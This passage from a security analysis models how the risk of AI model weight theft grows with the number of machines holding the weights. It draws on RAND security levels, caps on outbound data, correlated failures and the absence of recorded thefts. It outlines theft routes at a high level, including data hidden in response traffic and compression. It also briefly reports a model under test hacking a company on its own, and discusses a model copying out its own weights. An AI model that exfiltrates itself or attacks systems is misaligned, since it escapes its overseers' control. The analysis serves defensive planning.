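| Undermining access control | Exploiting a flaw in the login system | Little |
| Bypassing the main security system | Finding a poorly protected spare copy | Yes, if new sites or teams make spare copies |
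| Attacks specific to AI | Using a model's replies to train an imitation | Little |
| Unusual access to data or networks | Picking up signals that equipment emits | Yes, mainly through the number of sites |
| Physical access | Plugging a device into a server | Yes, mainly through the number of sites |
| Supply chain | Tampering with software that the company installs | Little, unless growth brings new suppliers |
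| Human intelligence | Bribing or threatening an employee | Little |

We cannot get an exponent by counting the rows, because some routes are far more likely than others. RAND's experts scored each route from 1 to 5 for five classes of attacker, but the scores describe how likely a single operation is to succeed, not how many operations take place. The experts also assumed that the victim is an average technology company with basic security. They counted an attack as successful if it brought the thief closer to the weights, so a real theft may need several successful attacks in a row.

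A company's habits can matter more than its size because they affect how many spare copies of the weights exist, such as backups, files left over from training and temporary copies that a researcher forgot to delete. Uber, for example, kept backups of user databases in a less secure system, where attackers found them. A careless company could have dozens of stray copies before its first customer, even though a careful one could serve a model from thousands of machines without leaving any.

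### Limits on copies and people

RAND sets out five security levels, each meant to stop more capable attackers than the last. At level 3, which should stop criminal groups and dishonest employees, a company keeps the weights in a few centrally managed locations. At most 20 people can make copies. Another 50 can work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and 100 can run their own code on them under a limit on output. Each new full copy needs approval from several people, including a senior executive.

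None of these limits rises with the size of the fleet. If a company followed them, tripling its replicas would not add anyone who could copy the weights, so the exponent for theft by those people would be about 0. In the breach data, by contrast, staff numbers usually rise with the size of the organisation. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless very few people, perhaps a few dozen, have access, while others thought such a large cut was unnecessary or impractical.

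Some companies have adopted parts of this approach. In May 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must authorise access to the weights. It aimed these controls mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers, and they may do much less against a state.

Thiergart and colleagues propose far stricter rules for resisting attacks by states. The network that holds the weights would have no outside connection. Within it, the weights would sit in "Weight Enclaves", each inside a single building and with no direct network link to any other enclave. Large transfers between enclaves would travel on encrypted physical media. The draft is mainly for a laboratory that uses its model to automate its own research, and the network it describes contains no system the public can reach.

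This excludes fleets that serve millions of customers. RAND also concluded in 2024 that its level 5 was not yet achievable, and that protecting public services to that standard needed more research. For now, a company that wants the strongest protection has to keep the model off the internet, so the question of how risk grows with the size of a public fleet mostly concerns fleets with weaker protection.

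Limiting copies protects a model's weights better than it protects the ideas behind the model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's levels to techniques and design knowledge. A company can centralise its weights on secured servers, but its techniques also exist in documents, conversations and employees' memories. The risk of losing those techniques should therefore depend more on the number of people and their devices than on the number of machines that run the model.

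### Why a larger fleet needs a looser cap on outbound data

Weights are much larger than most of the text a model produces, so a company can slow theft by capping how much data leaves its secure systems. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, a thief cannot have taken more than that, whatever the method. Anthropic's 2025 controls include early limits of this kind.

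RAND gives the example of a server that can send out 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, copying the 1.6-terabyte model would take about 450 years. But a thief may not need all of it. RAND warns that a version with only 4 bits per weight can still perform well, and that a quarter of some models might provide dangerous capabilities. If the original uses 16 bits per weight, a quarter of a 4-bit version is 100 gigabytes, which would take about 28 years to copy. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) examines how compression makes theft easier and recommends strict upload limits as one defence.

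Per-person caps can add up to a large total. RAND suggests that approved researchers could each receive 1 gigabyte of output a month, with the number of accounts fixed at, say, 50. One dishonest researcher would need more than eight years to take 100 gigabytes, but a thief who controlled all 50 accounts would need two months. That thief could take 600 gigabytes a year, more than a third of this model, although RAND also suggests a total limit of 1% a year.

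A public service is harder to protect because its cap on outgoing data must leave room for replies to customers, and the volume of replies grows with the fleet. Suppose each replica sends out 40 kilobytes of text a second and a thief can hide stolen data in 1% of the traffic. Taking 100 gigabytes would require about eight years with one replica, but three days with 1,000 replicas that each send a different piece. If the thief entered through a path that the whole fleet shares, extra replicas can speed up the theft without making a break-in more likely, which pushes the exponent up.

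A company can tighten the cap without turning customers away. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* proposes compressing replies, since text usually compresses much better than weights. It also suggests having the most capable models answer only short questions from a less capable model, which would write the full reply. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends letting servers send messages only in response to incoming requests, so that a compromised server cannot start sending data on its own. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* suggests also limiting transfers between internal systems, which could stop a thief from moving the weights to a server with a looser cap.

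Some of RAND's experts thought caps were very useful and easy to fit around legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and very disruptive. They may have disagreed partly because they had different settings in mind, since a research server that returns a few results can work under a much lower cap than a fleet that serves the public.

### One complete copy is the whole loss

In an ordinary company, most machines hold no large collection of customer records. Adding 1,000 laptops gives attackers more ways in, but it doesn't create more copies of the main database. In a fleet that runs an AI model, every replica holds the model's full weights. For a thief who breaks into machines one at a time, this pushes the exponent relating breach frequency to fleet size above the 0.5 to 0.6 that public records suggest for company revenue and market value, and towards 1.

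The breach data also include many events with no equivalent in weight theft, such as the theft of a laptop holding 600 patients' records. A stolen laptop counts as weight theft only if the weights are on it. Removing such events would raise the exponent if lost devices increase with organisation size more slowly than intrusions do, and lower it if they increase more quickly.

A second theft adds less harm than the first, unless it gives the weights to a more dangerous group. So the chance of at least one theft, which levels off at high risk, matters more than the expected number of thefts.

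Central management, by contrast, helps limit risk, because adding identical machines to a fleet need not add flaws. A company loses some of this advantage when it rents from several providers, because each may have its own equipment, administrators and building.

### A thief who chose the target

Much of the crime in insurers' claims and government surveys is opportunistic, so an organisation with more staff and machines is more likely to be hit by chance. A state that wants a particular model would instead deliberately target an organisation that holds it.

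Thiergart and colleagues plan for attacks comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. RAND estimates that the most capable states carry out only a handful of operations at their highest priority level, though leading cyber powers can run more than 100 a year at the level below. The number aimed at an AI company depends on what the state wants, and adding servers is unlikely to change this number much. If one operation already had a 90% chance of success against a small fleet, a larger fleet could raise that chance by at most a ninth, to 100%.

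Large companies may also attract more attackers because they have more to steal, which would raise the exponents in the breach data. A model doesn't become more valuable to a thief when it runs on more machines, so this effect should mostly disappear for fleets that hold model weights. A widely used model may attract more attention, but that comes from its abilities and fame.

For both reasons, the exponent on the number of identical machines should be lower when the attacker chooses the target. The effect of adding different sites or suppliers is less clear. A patient attacker can look for the weakest of them, so each new contractor may matter more to a state than to an opportunistic criminal. Eight of RAND's 38 routes are probably feasible only for the two most capable classes of attacker, and most breach records contain little evidence about how those routes depend on size.

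### Thefts that nobody notices

Customers often discover that a criminal has their data when someone misuses it, and a ransomware gang announces itself to its victim. But a state that copies weights can leave the original in place and run its copy in secret. RAND notes that most intrusions by states and similarly persistent groups go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said most of the well-resourced state attacks they knew about never became public.

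Even a known theft of model weights may not appear in the usual breach databases, because many of them depend on notification laws about personal information. A listed company that noticed a material theft might still have to tell investors.

Isolation makes secret copying harder but not impossible. RAND reports that many secret government networks automatically test for internet contact, even though they should have none. One expert said unintended contact happened about 300 times a year. A capable attacker could use such moments to send data out.

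Poor detection limits what we can learn from past exponents, though it does not itself change how the true risk grows. Large organisations detect and disclose breaches better, so correcting public records for this would lower any estimate we apply to weights. A larger fleet may also give an intruder more traffic to hide in, which would raise the true exponent for undetected thefts. We don't know which effect is larger, and there are too few known thefts of weights to test it.

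### What the known leaks have in common

RAND identifies at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently. In early 2023, Meta was giving the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for access, and someone posted a copy online. In January 2024, the French company Mistral confirmed a leak, and its chief executive said an employee of an early customer had released a compressed copy of an older model.

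The number of machines serving the model does not seem to have played any part in either case. Both companies had given complete copies to outsiders, so the relevant number was how many people and organisations had one. If each recipient has the same small, independent chance of leaking the weights, the risk rises in proportion to the number of recipients.

No later leak of a leading company's private weights seems to have become public by October 2026. This absence is weak evidence of safety, since the most capable thieves would try to keep a theft secret. The two leaks are too few to estimate a rate from, and both involved people who had legitimate access or received a copy from someone who did.

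Competitors can also copy a model's abilities without stealing its weights. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that American agencies accused six Chinese firms of large-scale distillation, which means training a new model on another model's replies. The targets included Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. Distillation needs no break-in, so the number of machines matters only if a larger fleet lets the imitator collect more replies. Where distillation works well enough, it may also reduce the incentive to steal the weights.

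### Attacks by AI systems

Most breach data come from years when people had to plan and carry out the difficult parts of an attack. In July 2026, an OpenAI model under test acted on its own to hack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* (2026). If such systems make skilled attacks easier, breach rates from earlier years will underestimate later rates, even for organisations that have not grown.

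The effect on the exponent is harder to predict. An attacker with unlimited patience could examine every machine for a missed update, which would make the number of machines matter more. But defenders could use similar systems to find and update those machines first.

A model could also try to copy its own weights out. Thiergart and colleagues treat this as a form of insider threat, though their draft has no measures specifically against it. With this threat, every replica is a possible thief as well as a target. If attempts arose independently in different conversations, their number would rise with use. If the same weakness in training made every replica behave alike, one replica could be almost as dangerous as 1,000, except that 1,000 could send out more data.

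## How might theft risk grow as machines holding the weights multiply?

A per-machine path to a model's weights requires a thief to compromise one particular machine, such as a server that missed an update, so every added machine is another opportunity. A shared path runs through something that all the machines depend on, such as an administrator's account or the system that holds the encryption keys, and its risk need not grow with their number. The simplest model with both kinds is

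yearly theft rate = a + p × N

where a is the rate of theft through shared paths, p is the rate through each machine, and N is the number of machines that hold the weights. If p is zero, the size exponent is 0, and if a is zero, it is 1. If neither is zero, the exponent rises as the fleet grows. How fast the risk grows therefore depends mostly on how much of today's risk comes through individual machines, which breach data from other organisations do not reveal.

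### Where the exponent comes from

The rates add because a year without theft requires that no theft occur through any path. The chance of no theft through the shared paths is exp(−a), and the chance of no theft through a given machine is exp(−p). If the paths fail independently, the chance of no theft at all is exp(−a) × exp(−p)^N = exp(−(a + pN)), so the annual probability of at least one theft is 1 − exp(−(a + pN)).

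The size exponent at a given N is the percentage by which the rate rises when N rises by 1%. That increase adds 1% to pN and nothing to a, so

exponent at N = pN ÷ (a + pN)

This is the per-machine paths' share of the total rate. It is close to 0 while shared paths dominate, reaches 0.5 when N equals a ÷ p, and approaches 1 as N grows further. A slope measured on a small fleet therefore understates how fast the risk will grow as the fleet expands.

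Reliability engineers use a more general version, the Marshall–Olkin model, which *Simple repair policies and decompositions for semi-coherent systems with simultaneous failures* (2026) applies to equipment repair. In that model, every possible set of components has its own kind of shock, which arrives at random and disables the whole set at once. The formula a + pN includes only shocks that hit the entire fleet or a single machine, so it omits anything in between, such as a break-in at one data centre. Adding a term g × G, where G is the number of data centres and g is the theft rate through each, would cover that case. G rises when a company builds new data centres, but not when it adds servers to existing ones.

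### A fleet that grows from 1,000 to 1,000,000 machines

Suppose, for illustration, that a company with 1,000 machines has a 1% chance per year of having its model weights stolen. The table shows how that chance changes with the number of machines under four assumptions.

| Assumption | 1,000 machines | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All risk is shared | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
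| Constant exponent of 0.5 | 1% | 3.1% | 9.6% | 27% |
| Nine tenths of the risk is shared at 1,000 machines | 1% | 1.9% | 10.4% | 64% |
| Every machine is an independent route | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | almost 100% |

At 100,000 machines, the two middle rows give nearly the same theft rate. With a constant exponent of 0.5, a fleet 100 times larger has √100, or 10, times the original rate. In the row with nine tenths shared, the shared part stays at 0.9 of the original rate while the per-machine part grows from 0.1 to 10, for a total of 10.9. Data from fleets of 1,000 and 100,000 machines could hardly distinguish the two. At a million machines, the theft rate is 32 times the original with the constant exponent and 101 times with nine tenths shared.

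With nine tenths shared, the exponent is 0.10 at 1,000 machines, 0.53 at 10,000 and 0.92 at 100,000. If the company could measure its theft rate as it grew from 1,000 machines to 2,000, it would find a rise of only 10%, which gives an exponent of 0.14. Projecting that exponent to 100,000 machines would give a yearly chance of 1.9%, less than a fifth of the true 10.4%.

The result also depends on the starting mix. If per-machine paths account for 1% of the risk at 1,000 machines, the yearly chance of theft at 100,000 is 2%. It rises to 27% if they account for 30%, and to 40% if they account for half. A security team could probably estimate this share more easily than an exponent, by listing the ways to reach the weights and judging which of them go through a single machine. But a small error in the estimate can matter a lot once the fleet grows. The team might reasonably ignore a path that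 accounts for 1% of today's risk, but if it is a per-machine path, it will contribute as much as all of today's risk once the fleet is a hundred times larger.

Security priorities should change for the same reason. At 1,000 machines, with 90% of the risk shared, halving the shared-path rate cuts the total by 45%, while halving the per-machine rate cuts it by 5%. At 100,000 machines, those reductions are 4% and 46%. To keep the yearly chance at 1% while the fleet grows a hundredfold, the company would have to make each machine a hundred times as hard to steal from, or reduce the shared risk as well.

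All of this assumes that *a* and *p* stay fixed. If a company improves its machines as it expands, *p* would fall. The value of *a* could rise with looser caps on outgoing data or longer searches for a common flaw.

### Can we use the exponents from company data instead?

The exponent of 0.5 or 0.6 that public records suggest describes company revenue and market value, so it is a doubtful substitute for estimates of a and p. If it also applied to the number of machines, a hundredfold larger fleet would have 10 or 16 times the theft rate, and the yearly chance in the example would be about 10% or 15%.

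But those exponents come from comparing different companies, so they do not describe what happens when one company adds more copies of a machine it already runs. Larger companies have better security, which lowers the exponents, but they also appeal more to attackers, which raises them. Nobody has measured either effect well enough to correct for it.

A second study of cities also found that comparing cities with each other gives a different exponent from following each city over time. *Cross-sectional Urban Scaling Fails in Predicting Temporal Growth of Cities* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) covered 275 Chinese cities from 2000 to 2016. Across the cities in a single year, built-up area rose with population to the power of 0.89 on average. The average exponent for individual cities over time was 1.17, excluding extreme values.

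A city's past growth was not a reliable guide to its later growth either. Built-up area grew faster than population in 38% of the cities between 2000 and 2008, and in 64% between 2008 and 2016. An AI company's exponent could likewise change from one period of expansion to the next, for example after the company starts renting machines from other providers.

An exponent measured across many organisations can stay steady for years without describing how each one grows. Marquis and Barthelemy found that the exponent for total wages across American cities barely changed between 1969 and 2015, although wages in individual cities followed very different paths. Similarly, Chubb's American claims gave an exponent near 0.4 in several different years, but a typical client's claims might not grow at that rate if the client expanded.

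An exponent of 0.5 is still a reasonable rough starting point. Real companies have both shared and per-machine weaknesses, and most of their exponents lie between 0 and 1, as the model also predicts. Larger companies usually spend more on security, and an AI company would probably do the same as its fleet grew. Exponents from company data include the effect of that spending, whereas a calculation with a fixed p leaves it out. Anyone planning for a larger fleet needs some number, and 0.5 avoids assuming either that extra machines add no risk or that each one adds the same risk.

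But much of this case would be just as strong without any breach data, since someone who knew only that the exponent lies between 0 and 1 might also choose the middle. How security spending would respond is also uncertain, because a company can add thousands of identical servers much faster than it can hire and train a security team. And if the risk comes from a mixture of shared and per-machine paths, a constant exponent can't describe how it grows. To match an exponent of 0.5, per-machine paths would have to account for 9% of the initial risk over a hundredfold expansion but 3% over a thousandfold expansion, and the same fleet can't start with both shares.

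Using the middle exponent, 0.5, also understates the average risk. If every exponent from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the average yearly chance of theft at 100,000 machines is 17%, compared with 10% for an exponent of 0.5, because the high exponents add more risk than the low ones remove. At a million machines, the average is 42%, compared with 27%. Anyone who starts from 0.5 should therefore still include the whole range in the calculation, and 0.5 is better suited to a threefold or tenfold expansion than to a thousandfold one.

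### Failures that happen together

The formula for the annual probability assumes that machines fail independently, but machines that run the same software often do not. Insurers have the same problem with their customers. Awiszus, Knispel and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling and Pricing Cyber Insurance*, distinguish three kinds of cyber risk:

| Kind of risk | Meaning for an insurer | Possible example in a fleet |
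|---|---|---|
| Idiosyncratic (individual) | One customer's incident is independent of the others' | A technician misconfigures one server |
| Systematic | Many customers have the same weakness | Every server runs software with the same flaw |
| Systemic | An incident spreads from one customer to another | A thief uses one server to break into the next |

*Models and Measures for Correlation in Cyber-Insurance* (Bohme and Kataria, 2006) distinguishes correlation among the systems inside one firm from correlation across firms. Insurers worry most about correlation across firms, because they might have to pay thousands of customers at once. For the theft of one company's weights, correlation among that company's machines matters more.

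Individual risks add up as they do in a + pN. For systematic risks, Awiszus and colleagues recommend a Cox process, which is a Poisson process whose rate varies at random. For example, suppose that theft can happen only through individual machines, and only in the one year in 20 when attackers discover a serious flaw in software that every machine runs. If the average chance of theft is 1% a year at 1,000 machines, the chance in a bad year must be 20%. At 10,000 machines it is 89% in a bad year, or 4.5% averaged over all years. At 100,000 machines theft is almost certain in a bad year, so the average is 5% and stays there however many machines the company adds.

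If the machines had been independent, the chance of theft at 100,000 machines would have been 63%. Systematic risk can therefore make growth in N matter less, and it makes the exponent fall rather than rise as the fleet grows. In this example, the chance of theft levels off at the chance of a bad year, so the company would gain more from finding flaws in its standard software than from running fewer copies of it.

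However the paths are correlated, the chance of at least one theft is no greater than the sum of each path's separate chance of leading to theft. This is Boole's inequality. Each path's chance must be its overall chance, including any bad years. The sum can be far higher than the true chance, as in this example.

Systemic risk is harder to include because each machine's chance of being compromised then depends on the other machines. In the epidemic models that Awiszus and colleagues describe, a machine's infection rate is proportional to the number of infected machines connected to it. Malware such as WannaCry and NotPetya spread between organisations in this way. Spreading can help a thief who has compromised a machine without weights reach a server that holds them. Once the thief has copied the weights from that server, spreading to another server with the same weights adds nothing.

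Suppose 1,000 servers hold the weights, another 9,000 machines connect to them, and a thief who gets into any of the 10,000 can reach a server with the weights. If all the machines are equally easy to enter, doubling the number of servers with weights raises the number of machines a thief could use by only 10%. The company would reduce the risk more by cutting the connections to the other 9,000 machines than by limiting the number of servers that hold the weights.

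Spreading can also push the exponent above 1. If doubling the fleet doubles both a thief's chance of getting in and their chance of then finding a server from which the weights can be copied, the risk of theft quadruples. This can continue only while both chances are small, since neither can exceed 100%.

### When a thief has to collect several pieces

The risk can rise even more steeply if each machine holds only a piece of the model and the thief has to collect the pieces separately. Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026), in *Unextractable Protocol Models*, analyse this problem for a network in which many strangers contribute computers to run a model together. Each computer holds one of S pieces, and the network runs R copies of every piece. An attacker who controls a small share q of the computers can leave and rejoin under new identities to receive different pieces. After T rounds,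 the chance of having them all is

[1 − (1 − q)^(RT)]^S

which is approximately (qRT)^S while qRT is small. Doubling the number of copies then multiplies the chance by 2^S, so the exponent on R is S.

Suppose a model is split into four pieces and a thief has a 10% chance per year of getting each one. The chance of getting all four is 0.01%. With ten times as many copies of each piece, the chance of getting any particular piece rises to 65%, and the chance of getting all four rises to 18%. Making the fleet ten times larger multiplies the risk by 1,800, although the original risk was tiny and the increase cannot continue at the same pace.

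This result depends on the attacker's share q staying the same as the network grows. If the attacker has a fixed number of computers and the network doubles, q halves and the extra copies give no advantage. An AI company's fleet is different because the company owns the machines or rents them from a known provider, so the thief has to break in. If servers are equally easy to break into at any fleet size, more copies help the thief. But the exponent is nearer to 1 if one break-in gives access to a whole replica.

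Long and colleagues also propose a defence against attackers who collect the pieces slowly. At regular intervals, computers that hold neighbouring pieces change their weights using a random matrix and its inverse. The changes cancel out, so the model works as before, but a piece stolen before a change does not fit one stolen well after it. For common model designs, the attacker has to get every piece within three consecutive rounds, and the chance of success falls to about (T − 2) × (3qR)^S. With S = 4 pieces, T = 1,000 rounds and qR = 0.0001, that is about 8 in a trillion, compared with 1 in 10,000 without the defence.

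In tests on two small language models, changing the weights every 30 seconds slowed replies by 3%. Training a working model from pieces of the weights taken at different times took at least 60% as much text as training one from scratch. Changing the weights would protect much less against a thief who controls a whole replica, because pieces taken at the same moment still fit together.

### What does the absence of known thefts tell us?

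According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), no theft of model weights had been confirmed and publicly documented as of December 2025. The leaks of Meta's and Mistral's models are a different kind of case because they came from people who had received copies. Without recorded thefts, we can put an upper limit on the theft rate but learn little about how it grows with the number of machines holding the weights.

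If the true rate is r thefts per laboratory per year, the chance of seeing none in T laboratory-years is exp(−rT). This falls to 5% when rT equals ln 20, or about 3, so the 95% upper limit on the rate is

r = 3 ÷ T

By the rule of three, if no thefts occur in n laboratory-years, the 95% upper limit on the theft rate is about 3/n per laboratory per year. Suppose five companies have each held valuable weights for six years without a theft. That makes 30 laboratory-years, so the limit is 0.1 thefts per laboratory per year. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, a guide for small medical trials, gives an exact limit on a probability, which here is 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or 9.5%.

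That is almost ten times the 1% assumed for the fleet of 1,000 machines. At 1% a year, there would be a 74% chance of no thefts in 30 laboratory-years, so it is unsurprising that none occurred. Bringing the upper limit down to 1% would take about 300 laboratory-years without a theft. Counting the two leaks as thefts would raise the limit from 3 ÷ T to 6.3 ÷ T, or about 0.2 a year.

The limit also assumes that someone would have noticed and reported any theft. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises medical researchers who find no side effects to ask how thoroughly a trial checked for them, how many patients it followed, and for how long. For weights, if only a fraction d of thefts become known, the limit is 3 ÷ (d × T). With 30 laboratory-years and a 10% chance that a theft becomes known, the limit is one theft per laboratory per year, which gives each laboratory a 63% chance of at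 least one theft in a year. Recent years should count for even less, because intrusions by states can go undiscovered for a long time.

Laboratory-years are not fully independent either. If the main danger is a flaw in chips that all five companies use, it could expose them all in the same year. In the extreme case, the 30 laboratory-years provide only six separate tests of that danger, and the upper limit on how often such a flaw leads to thefts is 3 ÷ 6, or once every two years.

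Even with perfect detection and full independence, we could not tell from the absence of thefts how risk depends on N. Under a + pN, the expected number of thefts is a × T plus p times the total machine-years. If the five companies averaged 1,000 machines each, they accumulated 30,000 machine-years. The evidence would then be consistent with a shared rate of up to 0.1 and no per-machine risk, or a per-machine rate of up to 0.0001 and no shared risk. At these upper limits, a company with 100,000 machines would still have a 9.5% yearly chance of theft in the first case, but in the second it would expect ten thefts a year and would almost certainly have at least one.

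Failed attempts are probably much more common than successful thefts, so they could provide evidence that successful thefts cannot. At the end of September 2026, the US congressman Ro Khanna asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI for data on all known attempts by China or other hostile actors to gain illegal access to their weights, according to Alper's Reuters story *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*. If the companies also recorded which path each attempt took, how far it got and how many machines held the weights at the time, researchers could begin to estimate a and p separately.
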